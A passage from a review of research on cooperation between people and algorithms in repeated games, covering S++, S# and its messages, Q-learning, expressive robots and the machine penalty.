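| **Points earned** | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| **Regret** | 0.40 | 0 |
| **Disappointment** | 0 | 0.36 |

A player who always cooperates sees the partner cooperate 20 times. Defecting against those 20 moves would have earned 1 point each time, so the player's regret is 0.40. But the partner cooperated only because the player did. A player who always defects has no regret, despite earning less than half as much. An algorithm that minimises regret therefore learns to defect, even with a partner who was ready to cooperate.

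Crandall's alternative, disappointment, compares the points a player earned with the points it would have earned by following the best expert from the start, given how the partner would have reacted. Lower disappointment always means more points. A player can't calculate disappointment during a game with an unknown partner because it doesn't know how the partner would have reacted, so the measure is useful only for evaluating algorithms afterwards.

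De Farias and Megiddo offer a more practical remedy. Their algorithm follows an expert for several rounds at a time and scores it only on the points it earned in those rounds. Against a tit for tat player who has been cooperating, defecting earns 1 point in the first round, compared with 0.6 for cooperating. But defecting for five rounds averages only 0.36 points per round, so the algorithm scores cooperating higher. It follows each expert for longer each time it returns to that expert, so it eventually learns how the partner responds. However, the guarantee they prove holds only in the long run, and people don't play for that long.

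### How S++ works

S++ also follows one expert for several rounds at a time, but its experts are more sophisticated and it chooses between them differently. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) describes the version that played against people.

Before the first round, S++ computes which deals the game allows. It weights the two players' payoffs in different ways and finds the joint plan with the highest total for each weighting. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, equal weights lead to joint cooperation, which gives each player 3 points. A weight of 0.9 on one player leads to a plan in which that player always defects and gets 5 points, while the other always cooperates and gets 0. S++ also evaluates alternating between two plans. If the pair alternates between joint cooperation and a one-sided defection by S++, S++ averages 4 points and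 the partner averages 1.5.

From these possibilities S++ selects five deals. One is the most equal. Two others are the best deal for each player that still gives the other at least as much as they could guarantee themselves. The last two add variety. Each deal then gives rise to two experts:

- A follower plays its part of the deal in every round, whatever the partner does.
- A trigger strategy plays its part too, but punishes a partner who breaks the deal until breaking it has cost the partner more than it gained.

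Suppose the deal is joint cooperation and the partner defects once, earning 5 points instead of 3. The trigger strategy responds by defecting. If the partner keeps defecting, it has 6 points after one round of punishment, the same as if it had kept to the deal. After a second round it has 7 points instead of 9, so the punishment ends. If the partner cooperates during the first round of punishment, one round is enough.

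Three more experts bring the total to thirteen. The first is a cautious strategy that guarantees the highest payoff the partner can't prevent, which in the prisoner's dilemma means always defecting. The second is what Crandall and colleagues call the preventative strategy. The third, MBRL-1, is itself a learning algorithm. It tracks how the partner tends to move after each combination of moves, calculates the best reply and occasionally tries something else.

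S++ also keeps an aspiration level, α, which is the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. Play then goes through the same steps again and again:

1. S++ calculates the potential of each expert, meaning the highest payoff it could expect from following that expert, and sets aside every expert whose potential is below α.
2. It picks one of the remaining experts by satisficing, which means settling for something good enough instead of looking for the best.
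3. It follows that expert for m rounds.
4. It updates its aspiration and its experts in the light of what happened.

*Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis and Arapostathis, 2011) describes satisficing in general as repeating an action that meets the player's aspiration and dropping one that doesn't. This is the principle behind win-stay lose-shift, but S++ applies it to whole strategies instead of single moves.

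The update in the last step is

α ← λ^m × α + (1 − λ^m) × R,

where R is the average payoff S++ received over the m rounds, not the reward for joint cooperation. The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more slowly the aspiration changes. Suppose that λ = 0.9, m = 5 and α = 3, and that S++ averages only 1 point over the five rounds. Since 0.9⁵ is about 0.59, the new aspiration is

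0.59 × 3 + 0.41 × 1 ≈ 2.18.

S++ can still try for joint cooperation, which is worth 3 points. After two more such blocks, its aspiration has fallen to about 1.41, and S++ will consider even the deal that gives it 1.5 points and the partner 4. If the pair had started cooperating after the first bad block, the aspiration would have risen to about 2.52 and then gradually towards 3. Once joint cooperation yields as much as its aspiration, nothing prompts S++ to switch.

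S++ often starts by trying to get more than a fair share. When two S++ players meet in Chicken, each first follows experts that exploit the other, and they turn to fair ones only when this fails. S++ learns to give way to a program that refuses to yield, but it keeps exploiting one that yields under pressure.

### A comparison of 25 algorithms

Crandall and colleagues compared S++ with 24 other algorithms in games with two players and two moves each. If each player ranks the four outcomes without ties, there are 144 such games, including the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the stag hunt. The algorithms played one another for 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds.

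At each length, the researchers ranked the algorithms in six ways. They looked at the average payoff over all games and partners, the share of partners against which an algorithm earned more than any other, and its worst relative result. They also simulated a population in which successful algorithms became more common over 10,000 generations, and ran two kinds of elimination tournament. S++ came first in 15 of the 18 rankings and second in the other three. These are some of the ranks for average payoff:

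| Algorithm | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S++** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Bully (insists on an outcome that favours itself)** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **MBRL-1** | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | 9 | 17 | 24 |
| **Generous tit for tat, adapted to all games** | 11 | 14 | 22 |
| **EEE (a later algorithm by de Farias and Megiddo)** | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| **Q-learning** | 17 | 17 | 7 |
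| **GIGA-WoLF (minimises regret)** | 14 | 19 | 23 |
| **Exp3 (minimises regret)** | 19 | 23 | 11 |
| **WMA (minimises regret)** | 21 | 21 | 15 |
| **Random moves** | 24 | 25 | 25 |

The simple strategies that do well in the prisoner's dilemma were only moderately successful across all the games, and they fell behind in longer games because they don't adapt. Q-learning, by contrast, did well only in games far longer than any person would play.

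The algorithms that minimise regret did poorly in games of the lengths that matter for people. The same principle is central to the programs that beat the best human poker players, but in two-player poker one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players can't both gain by cooperating. Exp3, one of the regret-minimising algorithms, rose to the middle of the field over 50,000 rounds, so it's fairer to call these methods slow and short-sighted than to say they never work.

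S++'s first place depends on which programs took part, as in Axelrod's tournaments, and Crandall had developed S++ himself. The ranks also don't show how much S++ won by. More importantly, they measure S++'s own payoff. It earned some of its points by cooperating with partners that cooperated and some by exploiting weak ones. Bully came close behind without being cooperative at all. Since every partner was a program, the comparison mainly shows that S++ can adapt quickly and in many games.

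### S++ with people

In the first experiment with people, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues recruited 58 participants on a university campus, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and paid them between $5 and $15 depending on their points. The participants played four games. These were the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken, a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which both players do best by taking turns to win, and Chaos, which the researchers designed so that nobody could easily see the right move. Each game lasted 50 to 57 rounds, and players didn't know the length. Their partner could be another person, S++, MBRL-1 or a program similar to tit for tat, and the researchers took care to hide which it was.

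With human partners, S++ earned about as much as people did, and MBRL-1 earned less. Pairs of S++ players earned more than pairs of people. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues concluded that algorithms were beginning to cooperate and compromise at least as well as people in these games.

Crandall and colleagues later drew a less optimistic conclusion from what appears to be the same experiment, because they looked at joint cooperation instead of points. When people played with S++, both players cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. The two findings are compatible because S++ had only matched the human standard, and pairs of people didn't cooperate consistently either.

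The figure of 30% is hard to compare with cooperation rates from other experiments. It averages four games, and in each one Crandall and colleagues counted a round as mutual cooperation if the pair played the "Nash bargaining solution", the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each could guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma this is ordinary joint cooperation, but in the variant of rock, paper, scissors the players have to find a pattern of turns. Some of the failures may therefore be failures to coordinate rather than defections. The participants also had little chance to practise any one game, and practice matters a great deal for cooperation between people.

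Nobody knew whether their partner was S++ or a human, so any difference between the two had to come from how they played. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how people would treat S++ if they knew what it was. It also doesn't show that S++ caused the low cooperation, since human partners had much the same trouble. In a later study with three games, people and S++ again seldom cooperated until Crandall and colleagues let them exchange messages, using a version of the algorithm they called S#.

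### What Q-learning learns, and what people do

Q-learning has none of the built-in knowledge about deals and punishments that S++ has a lot of, so it is a better test of what a machine learns from points alone. Economists are interested in it because programs of this type have learned to keep prices high in simulated markets. The comparison by Kasberger and colleagues, which did not pair people with algorithms, shows in detail how Q-learning differs from human learning.

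In its simplest version, the algorithm remembers only the last round. There are four possible situations, one for each combination of moves, and the algorithm keeps an estimate Q of the long-run value of cooperating and of defecting in each. After every round it revises one of these eight numbers:

new Q = (1 − η) × old Q + η × (points just earned + δ × best Q in the new situation).

The learning rate η sets how much a single round changes the estimates. The algorithm usually makes the move with the higher estimate but sometimes makes a random one, which happens less often as training goes on.

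Take δ = 0.9, η = 0.15 and the payoffs T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 from the study, with R at its highest value of 48. If both players defect for ever, each can expect 25/(1 − 0.9) = 250 points. Suppose that all eight estimates stand at 250 and the algorithm tries cooperating while its partner defects. It earns 12 points, and its estimate for cooperating falls:

0.85 × 250 + 0.15 × (12 + 0.9 × 250) ≈ 248.

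If the partner cooperates in the same round, the algorithm earns 48 instead and the estimate rises to about 253. So cooperation can take hold only if both algorithms try it at about the same time, often enough for the gains to outweigh the losses. That is much easier when R is high.

Kasberger and colleagues trained pairs of algorithms until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or for a billion rounds at most. They then measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds. The table gives the rates of own cooperation, with the algorithms first and people second:

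| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **δ = 0.5** | 0% / 8% | 0% / 21% | 3% / 45% |
| **δ = 0.75** | 0% / 19% | 0% / 60% | 31% / 68% |
| **δ = 0.9** | 9% / 36% | 39% / 80% | 66% / 89% |
| **δ = 0.95** | 38% / 52% | 55% / 83% | 60% / 88% |

In both groups, cooperation rises with R and nearly always with δ. (GPT-3.5, an old language model that the team tried in an earlier version of the study, responded to neither.) But the algorithms start cooperating only under much better conditions than people do. The clearest case is δ = 0.75 with R = 40, where the algorithms cooperated in fewer than 1% of rounds, compared with 60% for people, even though cooperation at this R is risk dominant from a δ of about 0.61 upwards.

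When Kasberger and colleagues raised the expected number of random trials of each move in each situation during training from 20 to 1,000, the algorithms cooperated slightly more than people at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48. With longer memories, the difference grew to between 8 and 14 percentage points. But in most of the games less favourable to cooperation, the algorithms cooperated even less than they had with fewer random trials. No single setting made them cooperate more than people in every version of the game.

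The algorithms also learned a strategy that nobody had described before, which Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift. It cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two players who use it alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection, so each cooperates half the time. At R = 48 it was the most common strategy at both higher values of δ, and it accounts for the odd drop from 66% to 60% in the table.

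The strategy probably starts by accident. When two algorithms keep defecting, each one's estimate for defecting may fall below its estimate for cooperating. If they switch at about the same time, they both earn R and continue to cooperate after joint defection. The strategy would do badly with a person, who could always defect and earn 50 and 25 in turn, an average of 37.5, compared with 36.5 for going along with the cycle. The algorithm's own average would then drop from 36.5 to 18.5.

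Whether a person would meet such an algorithm depends on how it is trained. In the main experiment each algorithm had the same partner throughout, but people in a laboratory change partners after every supergame. When Kasberger and colleagues trained algorithms in groups of ten with changing partners, the algorithms cooperated less. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation relied on grim trigger. Cooperation stayed below 10% except at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48.

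The human rates include the rounds in which people were still learning, but the algorithms' rates come only from after training, so the two are not fully comparable. Even so, people did better after a few supergames than the algorithms did after millions of rounds. People start with a lifetime of practice at cooperating, and they can guess at a partner's intentions. The study is strong evidence that Q-learning is a poor model of human play. It is weaker evidence about mixed pairs, because an algorithm trained with other algorithms has never played with a partner who expects cooperation from the start.

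### People against programs that learned from people

Blonski and colleagues trained their programs on human play and then had people play against the programs. The payoffs were T = 120, R = 90, P = 40 and S = 0, which makes cooperation risk dominant when the continuation probability δ is above 7/12, or about 0.58. Of the three values of δ they used, only 0.85 is above this threshold.

The researchers built the imitator first. At the start of each supergame, it picks one real participant who had played against other people at the same δ. In every round, it looks up what that participant did after the same history of moves and copies one of those choices at random. If no history matches, it matches only the last round's moves, and if that also fails, it uses other participants' choices. The imitator therefore reproduces individual quirks as well as average behavior.

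The second program, the optimiser, used a close relative of Q-learning to find the strategy that earned the most against the imitator. Blonski and colleagues tested versions of different complexity and kept the highest-earning one, which takes account of what both players did in the first round and the previous round. In the first round it never cooperated at δ = 0.4 or 0.55 and always did at 0.85. It had learned to open exactly as the theory of risk dominance recommends, though nobody had programmed the theory into it.

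Participants knew which type of partner they had. In the table, the share of people who opened with cooperation excludes the first three of the ten supergames, and points are averages per round.

| δ | Partner | People opening with cooperation | Person's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.4** | Human | 41% | 57 | 57 |
| | Imitator | 26% | 60 | 46 |
| | Optimiser | 10% | 37 | 47 |
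| **0.55** | Human | 53% | 61 | 61 |
| | Imitator | 30% | 65 | 47 |
| | Optimiser | 8% | 37 | 45 |
| **0.85** | Human | 77% | 70 | 70 |
| | Imitator | 65% | 66 | 63 |
| | Optimiser | 57% | 87 | 56 |

The imitator kept cooperating about as often as people do with each other, while the people facing it cooperated less. At the two lower values of δ, they earned clearly more than the imitator as a result. Because the imitator's moves came from human play, comparing it with human partners nearly isolates the effect of knowing that the partner is a machine. The comparison is imperfect because the imitator can only repeat what participants did with human partners, so it can't become warier after several people exploit it, as a real participant could.

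The reason people cooperated little with the optimiser depends on δ. At 0.4 and 0.55 the program never opened with cooperation, and people learned not to either. More than half opened with cooperation in the first supergame, but hardly anyone did by the tenth. People would probably have stopped cooperating with a human partner who played this way too. At 0.85 the program always opened with cooperation, yet people did so less often than with human partners. Blonski and colleagues conclude that distrust of the algorithm outweighed its friendly behaviour. People may instead have been reacting to its description, since they knew that it maximised its own payoff. The experiment had no human partners with that description, so it can't separate the two explanations.

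At δ = 0.85, the optimiser was a good partner for people but did badly for itself, which cooperation rates alone would not show. A person and the optimiser together earned about 143 points a round, slightly more than the 139 that two people earned together, but the person got most of it. The optimiser even earned less than the imitator. The two players in a round earn different amounts only when one defects and the other cooperates, and the difference is then 120 points. The average gap was 31 points, so in every 100 rounds, people defected on the optimiser while it cooperated in about 26 more rounds than the reverse.

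A likely reason is that the optimiser had trained for the wrong opponents. The imitator reproduces how people treat other people. At δ = 0.85, people playing each other opened with cooperation 77% of the time, but the people the optimiser met did so only 57% of the time. Training on records of human play can't prepare a program for people who change their behaviour because they are facing a program. The optimiser had also finished learning before the experiment began, so it couldn't adapt. Even if it had kept learning, it would have had only about 67 rounds with each person (ten supergames at δ = 0.85), and most of the algorithms that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested were still playing more or less at random after that many rounds.

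## Signalling intentions with set messages and expressions

An algorithm that only makes moves leaves its partner to guess what it is planning, and people and S++ seldom cooperated until they could exchange messages. The messages were cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly affect the points, don't bind anyone and can't be checked by the receiver. If a player promises to cooperate and then defects, both players get the same points as if neither had spoken. A smile or a guilty look on a robot's face is also cheap talk.

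### How talk that binds nobody can change play

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, non-binding messages shouldn't affect whether players cooperate. Every player wants their partner to cooperate, so even someone who plans to defect has good reason to promise cooperation. And a player who receives that promise earns more by defecting, even if they believe it.

In a repeated game, a promise can determine whether a pair reaches the good equilibrium or the bad one. With payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 and δ = 0.8, opening with cooperation is worth the risk if the chance of meeting a grim trigger player is above about 27%. A player who puts this chance at 20% will defect, but if a message from the partner raises that estimate to 40%, with the payoffs unchanged, the player will cooperate.

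The message may be a lie. A player who plans to defect throughout can expect 105 points if the partner believes the promise and 85 otherwise, so lying can gain 20 points. An honest grim trigger player gains 82 points if the partner believes the promise (150 instead of 68). Since both have a reason to send the same message, the message alone is weak evidence of what the sender will do. But the partner discovers the lie after the first move, so the liar benefits from it in only one round.

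Talk also helps players find plans that are hard to work out from moves alone. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, 2020) studied this with a game called the Block Dilemma. Two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. Each player earns the value of their blocks if all three share a colour, share a shape or have nothing in common, and otherwise loses money. The players earn the most by taking turns at collecting the squares, the most valuable set, but whoever gives up the squares first has to trust the other to do the same later. Splitting the blocks more evenly in every round is safer but pays less.

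Ten pairs of people played 15 rounds in silence, and none of them took turns with the squares. They mostly settled for the safer split and earned an average of $0.67 each per round. Ten pairs who could talk freely earned $1.08, and many took turns, often from the first round. In one pair, a player agreed that taking turns would be best and then took the squares three times in a row. The other player wondered aloud whether to retaliate and retaliated in the next round, which left both without a valid set. After that they took turns until the end.

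Talk can also help after a mistake. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let people announce their intended move in a repeated game where random errors could make a player who had announced cooperation defect. They found that announcements raised cooperation when the returns from it were high, but at first lowered it when the returns were low. This suggests that talk helps mainly where people already have a good reason to cooperate.

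### How S# turns its plans into messages

Most learning algorithms can't describe their strategies in words because they store what they have learned as long lists of numbers. The strategies of S++ are easier to describe, because most of its thirteen experts follow a plan that a person would understand, such as "we both cooperate, and I punish you if you don't". Crandall and colleagues used this to build S# (pronounced "S sharp"), which plays like S++ but also sends and responds to messages.

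Each expert comes with a state machine, a set of situations with rules for moving from one to the next. A move between situations can trigger one or more set phrases. For a trigger strategy, the sequence is:

1. At the start, S# proposes the deal and threatens to punish the partner for breaking it.
2. If the partner keeps to the deal, S# sends praise.
3. If the partner breaks the deal, S# sends a complaint. If the partner also gained by breaking it, S# announces a punishment.
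4. During the punishment, S# sends messages expressing pleasure at the partner's losses.
5. Once the partner has lost more than it gained, S# sends a message of forgiveness and proposes the deal again.

These events do not depend on the rules of a particular game, so the same state machine works in every game. Only the proposals have to name specific moves. When a plan takes too many moves to spell out, as in games with blocks, S# uses vaguer phrases such as "Let's cooperate" and relies on the partner to work out the details.

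S# also uses its partner's proposals to narrow its choice of expert. If the proposed plan could earn S# at least its aspiration level, it considers only experts that follow that plan. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the partner proposes joint cooperation, which is worth 3 points. If S#'s aspiration level is 3, it goes straight to the experts built on joint cooperation, which S++ might have reached only after trying several others. If its aspiration level is 3.5, it chooses an expert as S++ would.

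A dishonest partner could exploit this by repeatedly proposing cooperation and then defecting. S# therefore considers a partner's proposals less often if the partner has broken earlier ones. It also stops sending messages if the partner keeps ignoring S#'s proposals, because announcing its plans makes it easier to exploit. Crandall and colleagues add that people use silence to show displeasure, so S#'s silence may also act as a mild punishment.

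The following exchange is invented as an illustration, but the quoted messages come from a university press release that Neuroscience News reprinted. S# is following a trigger strategy that offers joint cooperation, and the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before round 1, S# proposes that both cooperate and threatens to punish a defection. Both cooperate and get 3 points, and S# sends "Sweet. We are getting rich!" In round 2 the person defects and gets 5 points while S# gets 0. S# sends "Curse you!" and "You will pay for that!" In round 3 S# defects while the person cooperates, and S# sends "In your face!" The person has now earned 5 points over the last two rounds instead of the 6 from keeping to the deal, so S# stops punishing. It sends a forgiving message and repeats its proposal, and in round 4 both cooperate. Each has 11 points after four rounds, one fewer than if both had cooperated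 throughout.

Without the messages, the person would not have known whether S#'s defection in round 3 was a short punishment, a permanent one or an attempt at exploitation. The messages explain why S# defected and how the person can restore cooperation.

### S# with people

Messages made a large difference to how well a forerunner of S# cooperated with people. In *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner* (Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues, 2015), 48 people first played without messages, either with each other, with a relative of S++ or with a regret-minimising algorithm that has done well in poker. One of the games was a maze with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, in which joint cooperation was worth 16 points a round. After about 50 rounds, people and both algorithms were still earning only about 10 points with a human partner. With messages added, the relative of S++ learned to cooperate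 with people nearly as well as people did with each other.

Crandall and colleagues then ran three studies with a total of 220 participants and 472 repeated games. In the final study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the alternator game with each other and with S#. In the alternator game, players do best by taking turns getting the larger payoff. The computer hid the partner's identity. In some conditions, both players could send messages before each round, choosing from the 19 phrases available to S#. Neither could see the other's message before sending their own.

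Messages doubled the rate of joint cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. They also helped pairs start cooperating sooner. People rated S# and human partners about equally for intelligence, how clear their intentions were and how useful their messages were. They were about as likely to think S# was human as to think a human partner was.

Two S# players did best of all. Even without messages, they cooperated as often as two people did with messages, and with messages they were far more consistent. People needed the messages more than S# did. Messages can't be the whole reason S# succeeded, because its way of choosing strategies already worked well with a partner that chose in the same way.

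### Loyalty and honesty

Crandall and colleagues attribute the S# pairs' lead to loyalty and honesty. Loyalty here means not defecting once cooperation is under way. After two consecutive rounds of joint cooperation, S# usually kept cooperating, but many people did not, and nearly all of those who defected earned less as a result. S# also usually did what it had proposed, while many people broke their word. Crandall told BYU News, Brigham Young University's press service, that about half of the people lied at some point.

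The researchers estimated how often human pairs would have cooperated if everyone had been as loyal and honest as S# but had otherwise behaved exactly as they did. The estimate was nearly as high as the rate for S# pairs. But people who felt bound by their promises might have made fewer of them, and players whose partners never let them down might have become either more trusting or more tempted to defect. The estimate shows where human pairs lost cooperation, but it is weak evidence of how often honest people would cooperate.

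S# announces the plan it is about to follow because its designers built it to, not because it learned to be honest from the game. Designers can choose to give a machine this advantage over a person, but they could just as easily make the same state machines announce cooperation before every defection.

The studies have other limits. People played with S# in only five games, all with two players who could see each other's payoffs and moves. The participants could send only set phrases, so the human pairs could not negotiate as freely as the talking pairs in the Block Dilemma. Crandall and colleagues report that S# matched people, but those people were limited to the vocabulary of S#. The participants also did not know that S# was a machine, and knowing this can make people less cooperative.

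### Does it matter how a machine puts things?

S# sent significantly more threats and hostile messages than people did, while people sent more praise. Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018), in *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*, examined whether a friendlier tone would help. They kept the events that trigger a message but changed the wording to create four personas:

- One was polite and appreciative, following the advice of Dale Carnegie's book *How to Win Friends and Influence People*.
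- One belittled the partner and took the credit when things went well.
- One stated facts without emotions or opinions.
- One listened to proposals but never spoke.

Each of the 96 participants played four games, one with each persona. S# chose the partner's moves for half of the participants, and a more lenient but less successful algorithm chose them for the other half. The researchers measured how often people cooperated and how many points the algorithm earned. They also asked people what they thought of the partner and whether they would like to play with it again, because people outside a laboratory can often walk away from a partner they dislike.

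Oudah and colleagues conclude that the best algorithm quickly learned an effective strategy, explained what it was doing and was polite. Algorithms that lacked any of the three did worse. So S#'s gloating in the illustration above is probably a mistake, even though S#'s messages doubled cooperation. The messages seem to be valuable mainly for the information they carry.

### Robots that people can see and hear

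The participants in these studies typed or clicked at a computer and didn't know what their partner was. Whiting and colleagues instead used S# to control a visible robot, Tibor, which had an arm to pick up blocks, a voice and a face on a screen. Forty-five people each played 15 rounds of the Block Dilemma with it. All of them could speak to it in set phrases, and it took their proposals into account. The researchers varied only the robot's own signals. With some people, it said what it proposed and what it expected of them. With others, it changed its expression, followed them with its eyes and commented on its feelings. The rest got both kinds of signal or neither.

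People and the robot cooperated in about 25% of rounds when the robot gave no signals, and more than twice as often in each of the other three conditions. When the robot announced its strategy, people earned $0.76 a round instead of $0.46, and the robot earned $1.04 instead of $0.76. It's less obvious why expressions and small talk alone helped, since they didn't tell people whose turn it was to take the squares. But the robot's expressions matched the internal state of S#, so people may have been able to tell from its face whether it was satisfied with a round.

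The signals seem to have helped people reach an agreement with the robot to take turns. Even when the robot was silent, eight of the twelve people playing with it proposed taking turns with the squares, but only three managed it. When the robot gave signals of either kind, 23 of the 28 people who discussed taking turns with it did so.

Whiting and colleagues also tested whether people had cooperated so little with the silent robot because it was a robot. Ten people played in silence with a human partner who was secretly following instructions from S#. The results were similar to those with the silent robot. Both players lost money in significantly more rounds than in ordinary human pairs, and the participants earned only about half as much. The strategy therefore seems to be the main cause. People who can't talk prefer the safer split, but S# initially excludes it because it pays too little,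 so the two fail to coordinate. However, with only ten pairs in each group, the drop in overall cooperation was just short of significant, and the experiment can't rule out that seeing a robot also made some difference.

The robot could be unfair even when its messages were clear. In 12 of the 22 games in which it announced its strategy, it proposed at least once that it should always get the squares, while people proposed this for themselves in four. The robot also profited more from cooperation than its partners did, earning $0.90 a round to their $0.61 across all conditions.

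A short spoken reaction can also help after a round has gone badly. Maggioni and Rossignoli (2021), in *If it Looks like a Human and Speaks like a Human*, had Italian students play one round of a prisoner's dilemma online, for real money, without knowing who or what their partner was. The students then came to a laboratory to meet the partner, who was either a doctoral student or a humanoid robot called NAO. If at least one of the players had defected, half of the partners, chosen at random, responded with an apology, a reprimand or an expression of disappointment. The table shows how many students cooperated in the next round:

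| Partner | No spoken reaction | Spoken reaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot** | 38% | 63% |
| **Human** | 56% | 74% |

The reaction helped both kinds of partner, and the difference between the two effects was not significant. The robot's disadvantage shrank from 18 percentage points to 11 and was no longer significant, but with fewer than 85 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size. Maggioni and Rossignoli therefore go too far in concluding that the reaction eliminates the disadvantage. The study also can't show whether the reaction made the robot seem more human or simply reminded people that cooperating is the decent thing to do. The researchers analysed only one choice after the reaction, so the effect might not last.

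### Smiles and guilty looks

Facial expressions can suggest what a player wants, even though they contain no proposal. In *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*, de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch had students play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner shown on screen as an animated face. The partner was always a program that defected in the first round and then played tit for tat, but half of the students believed they were playing with another person. The cooperative version of the face showed joy after joint cooperation and guilt after exploiting the student. The competitive version did the opposite. Both versions followed the same rule for choosing moves, so any difference had to come from the face or from what students believed about the partner.

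| Supposed partner | Cooperative face | Competitive face |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 73% | 55% |
| **Program** | 64% | 54% |

These figures are the share of rounds in which the students cooperated. The face had a significant effect for the supposed human but not for the program, and de Melo and colleagues conclude that people respond less to a program's expressions. However, this doesn't show that the two effects differ, and a direct test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.49). The analysis also left out 42 of the 126 students because they had not seen both expressions. Whether a student saw both depended partly on how they had played.

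*Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019) reports a much larger experiment, with 945 people in Japan and the United States. The partner had a face typical of one country or the other. When the face was typical of the country the participant was not from, people cooperated less with a supposed machine (34% of rounds) than with a supposed human (41%). This gap was significant when the partner's expressions were competitive or neutral but not when they were cooperative, whereas in the smaller study the gap was widest with the cooperative face. The larger sample deserves more weight, so there is little reason to think that people disregard a machine's friendly expressions.

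The effect of facial expressions may be modest. With partners from the other country, people cooperated in 45% of rounds when the face was cooperative, 39% when it was neutral and 29% when it was competitive. The difference between cooperative and neutral was not significant. Looking pleased about exploiting someone probably reduces cooperation more than a well-timed smile increases it.

### When people believe a signal

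People judge a machine's signals against what it does. de Melo and Terada (2020), in *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, gave cooperative or competitive expressions to the extortionate and generous programs that Hilbe and colleagues had used. The 321 participants believed they were playing with other people. Expressions changed how much participants cooperated with the generous program but made no significant difference with the extortionate one. Participants also rated the cooperative expressions as less genuine when they came from the extortionate program.

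The programs' rules may explain this. The cooperative face showed joy after joint cooperation and regret after the program exploited a cooperating participant, but the extortionate program then defected 31% of the time in the first case and 46% in the second. The generous program always cooperated in both situations, so its expressions accurately predicted its next move. Participants had 20 rounds to notice the difference. The programs' moves also accounted for roughly ten times as much of the variation in cooperation as their faces did.

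Promises probably work the same way. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022) describes a six-round prisoner's dilemma in which the partner, an AI or a human, proposed cooperation and then kept or broke its word. When the partner proposed cooperation in the first round, 80% to 90% of participants agreed, and more than three quarters kept their promise. Across the rounds, about 60% to 80% went on proposing and choosing cooperation with a partner that kept its word, whether it was an AI or a human. They were less likely to do so with a partner that broke its word.

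A machine's signal therefore has to indicate something about its next move that people can understand, and the move has to match it. This is easier for a machine like S#, which takes its messages from the plan it is following, than for one that generates its messages and moves separately. Even an accurate signal may not persuade people if it announces an unfair plan, as Tibor's often did. A machine that does what it says still needs some protection against people who break their promises, which is why S# takes their messages into account less often.

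## How people treat a partner they know to be a machine

S# matched human partners in experiments where people did not know it was a machine. But people usually cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine than with one they believe to be human, a difference called the machine penalty. In an early study from 1996, Kiesler, Sproull and Waters had people talk to a computer or a person and then play a prisoner's dilemma with that partner. People broke promises to the computer more readily than to the person.

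The two main explanations for why people defect against a machine are distrust and exploitation. People may expect the machine to defect and so defect to protect themselves, or they may expect it to cooperate and take advantage of that. Designers need to know which explanation is right because a machine that cooperates reliably can overcome distrust once people notice, but it also becomes easier to exploit.

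Researchers can't tell from choices in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma whether people defect against a machine because they distrust it or because they want to exploit it, since defecting earns more whatever the player expects the machine to do. They can either ask people what they expect or use games in which distrust and exploitation lead to different moves.

### Separating distrust from exploitation

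Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, did both. They recruited online workers in the United States, who each played one round of one game with an anonymous person or an AI agent. The agent cooperated as often as people in the same role had done, and the researchers told participants that it was being developed to reason similarly to humans. Each point was worth two cents. These were the payoffs, with the cooperator's points first when only one player cooperates:

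| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust game** | 70, 70 | 0, 100 | 30, 30 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 70, 70 | 0, 100 | 30, 30 |
| **Chicken** | 70, 70 | 20, 100 | 0, 0 |
| **Stag hunt** | 100, 100 | 0, 50 | 50, 50 |

In this simplified trust game, the first mover can end the game at once with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second mover. The second mover then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first mover. The players in the other games choose at the same moment. The table shows how many people cooperated and how many expected their partner to:

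| Game | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI | Expected human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust, first mover** | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| **Trust, second mover** | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| **Chicken** | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| **Stag hunt** | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The clearest evidence comes from second movers in the trust game, who already knew that their partner had cooperated, so distrust could not affect their choice. Three quarters of them cooperated in return when their partner was a person, but only a third did when it was an AI agent. First movers, who had to trust their partner, cooperated with people and AI agents about equally.

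The results from Chicken are also evidence against distrust as the reason people cooperate less with machines. If a player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p, cooperating earns 70p + 20(1 − p) points on average and defecting earns 100p, so cooperating is better only when p is below 40%. Someone who expected a machine to defect should therefore have cooperated with it more often, but people cooperated less.

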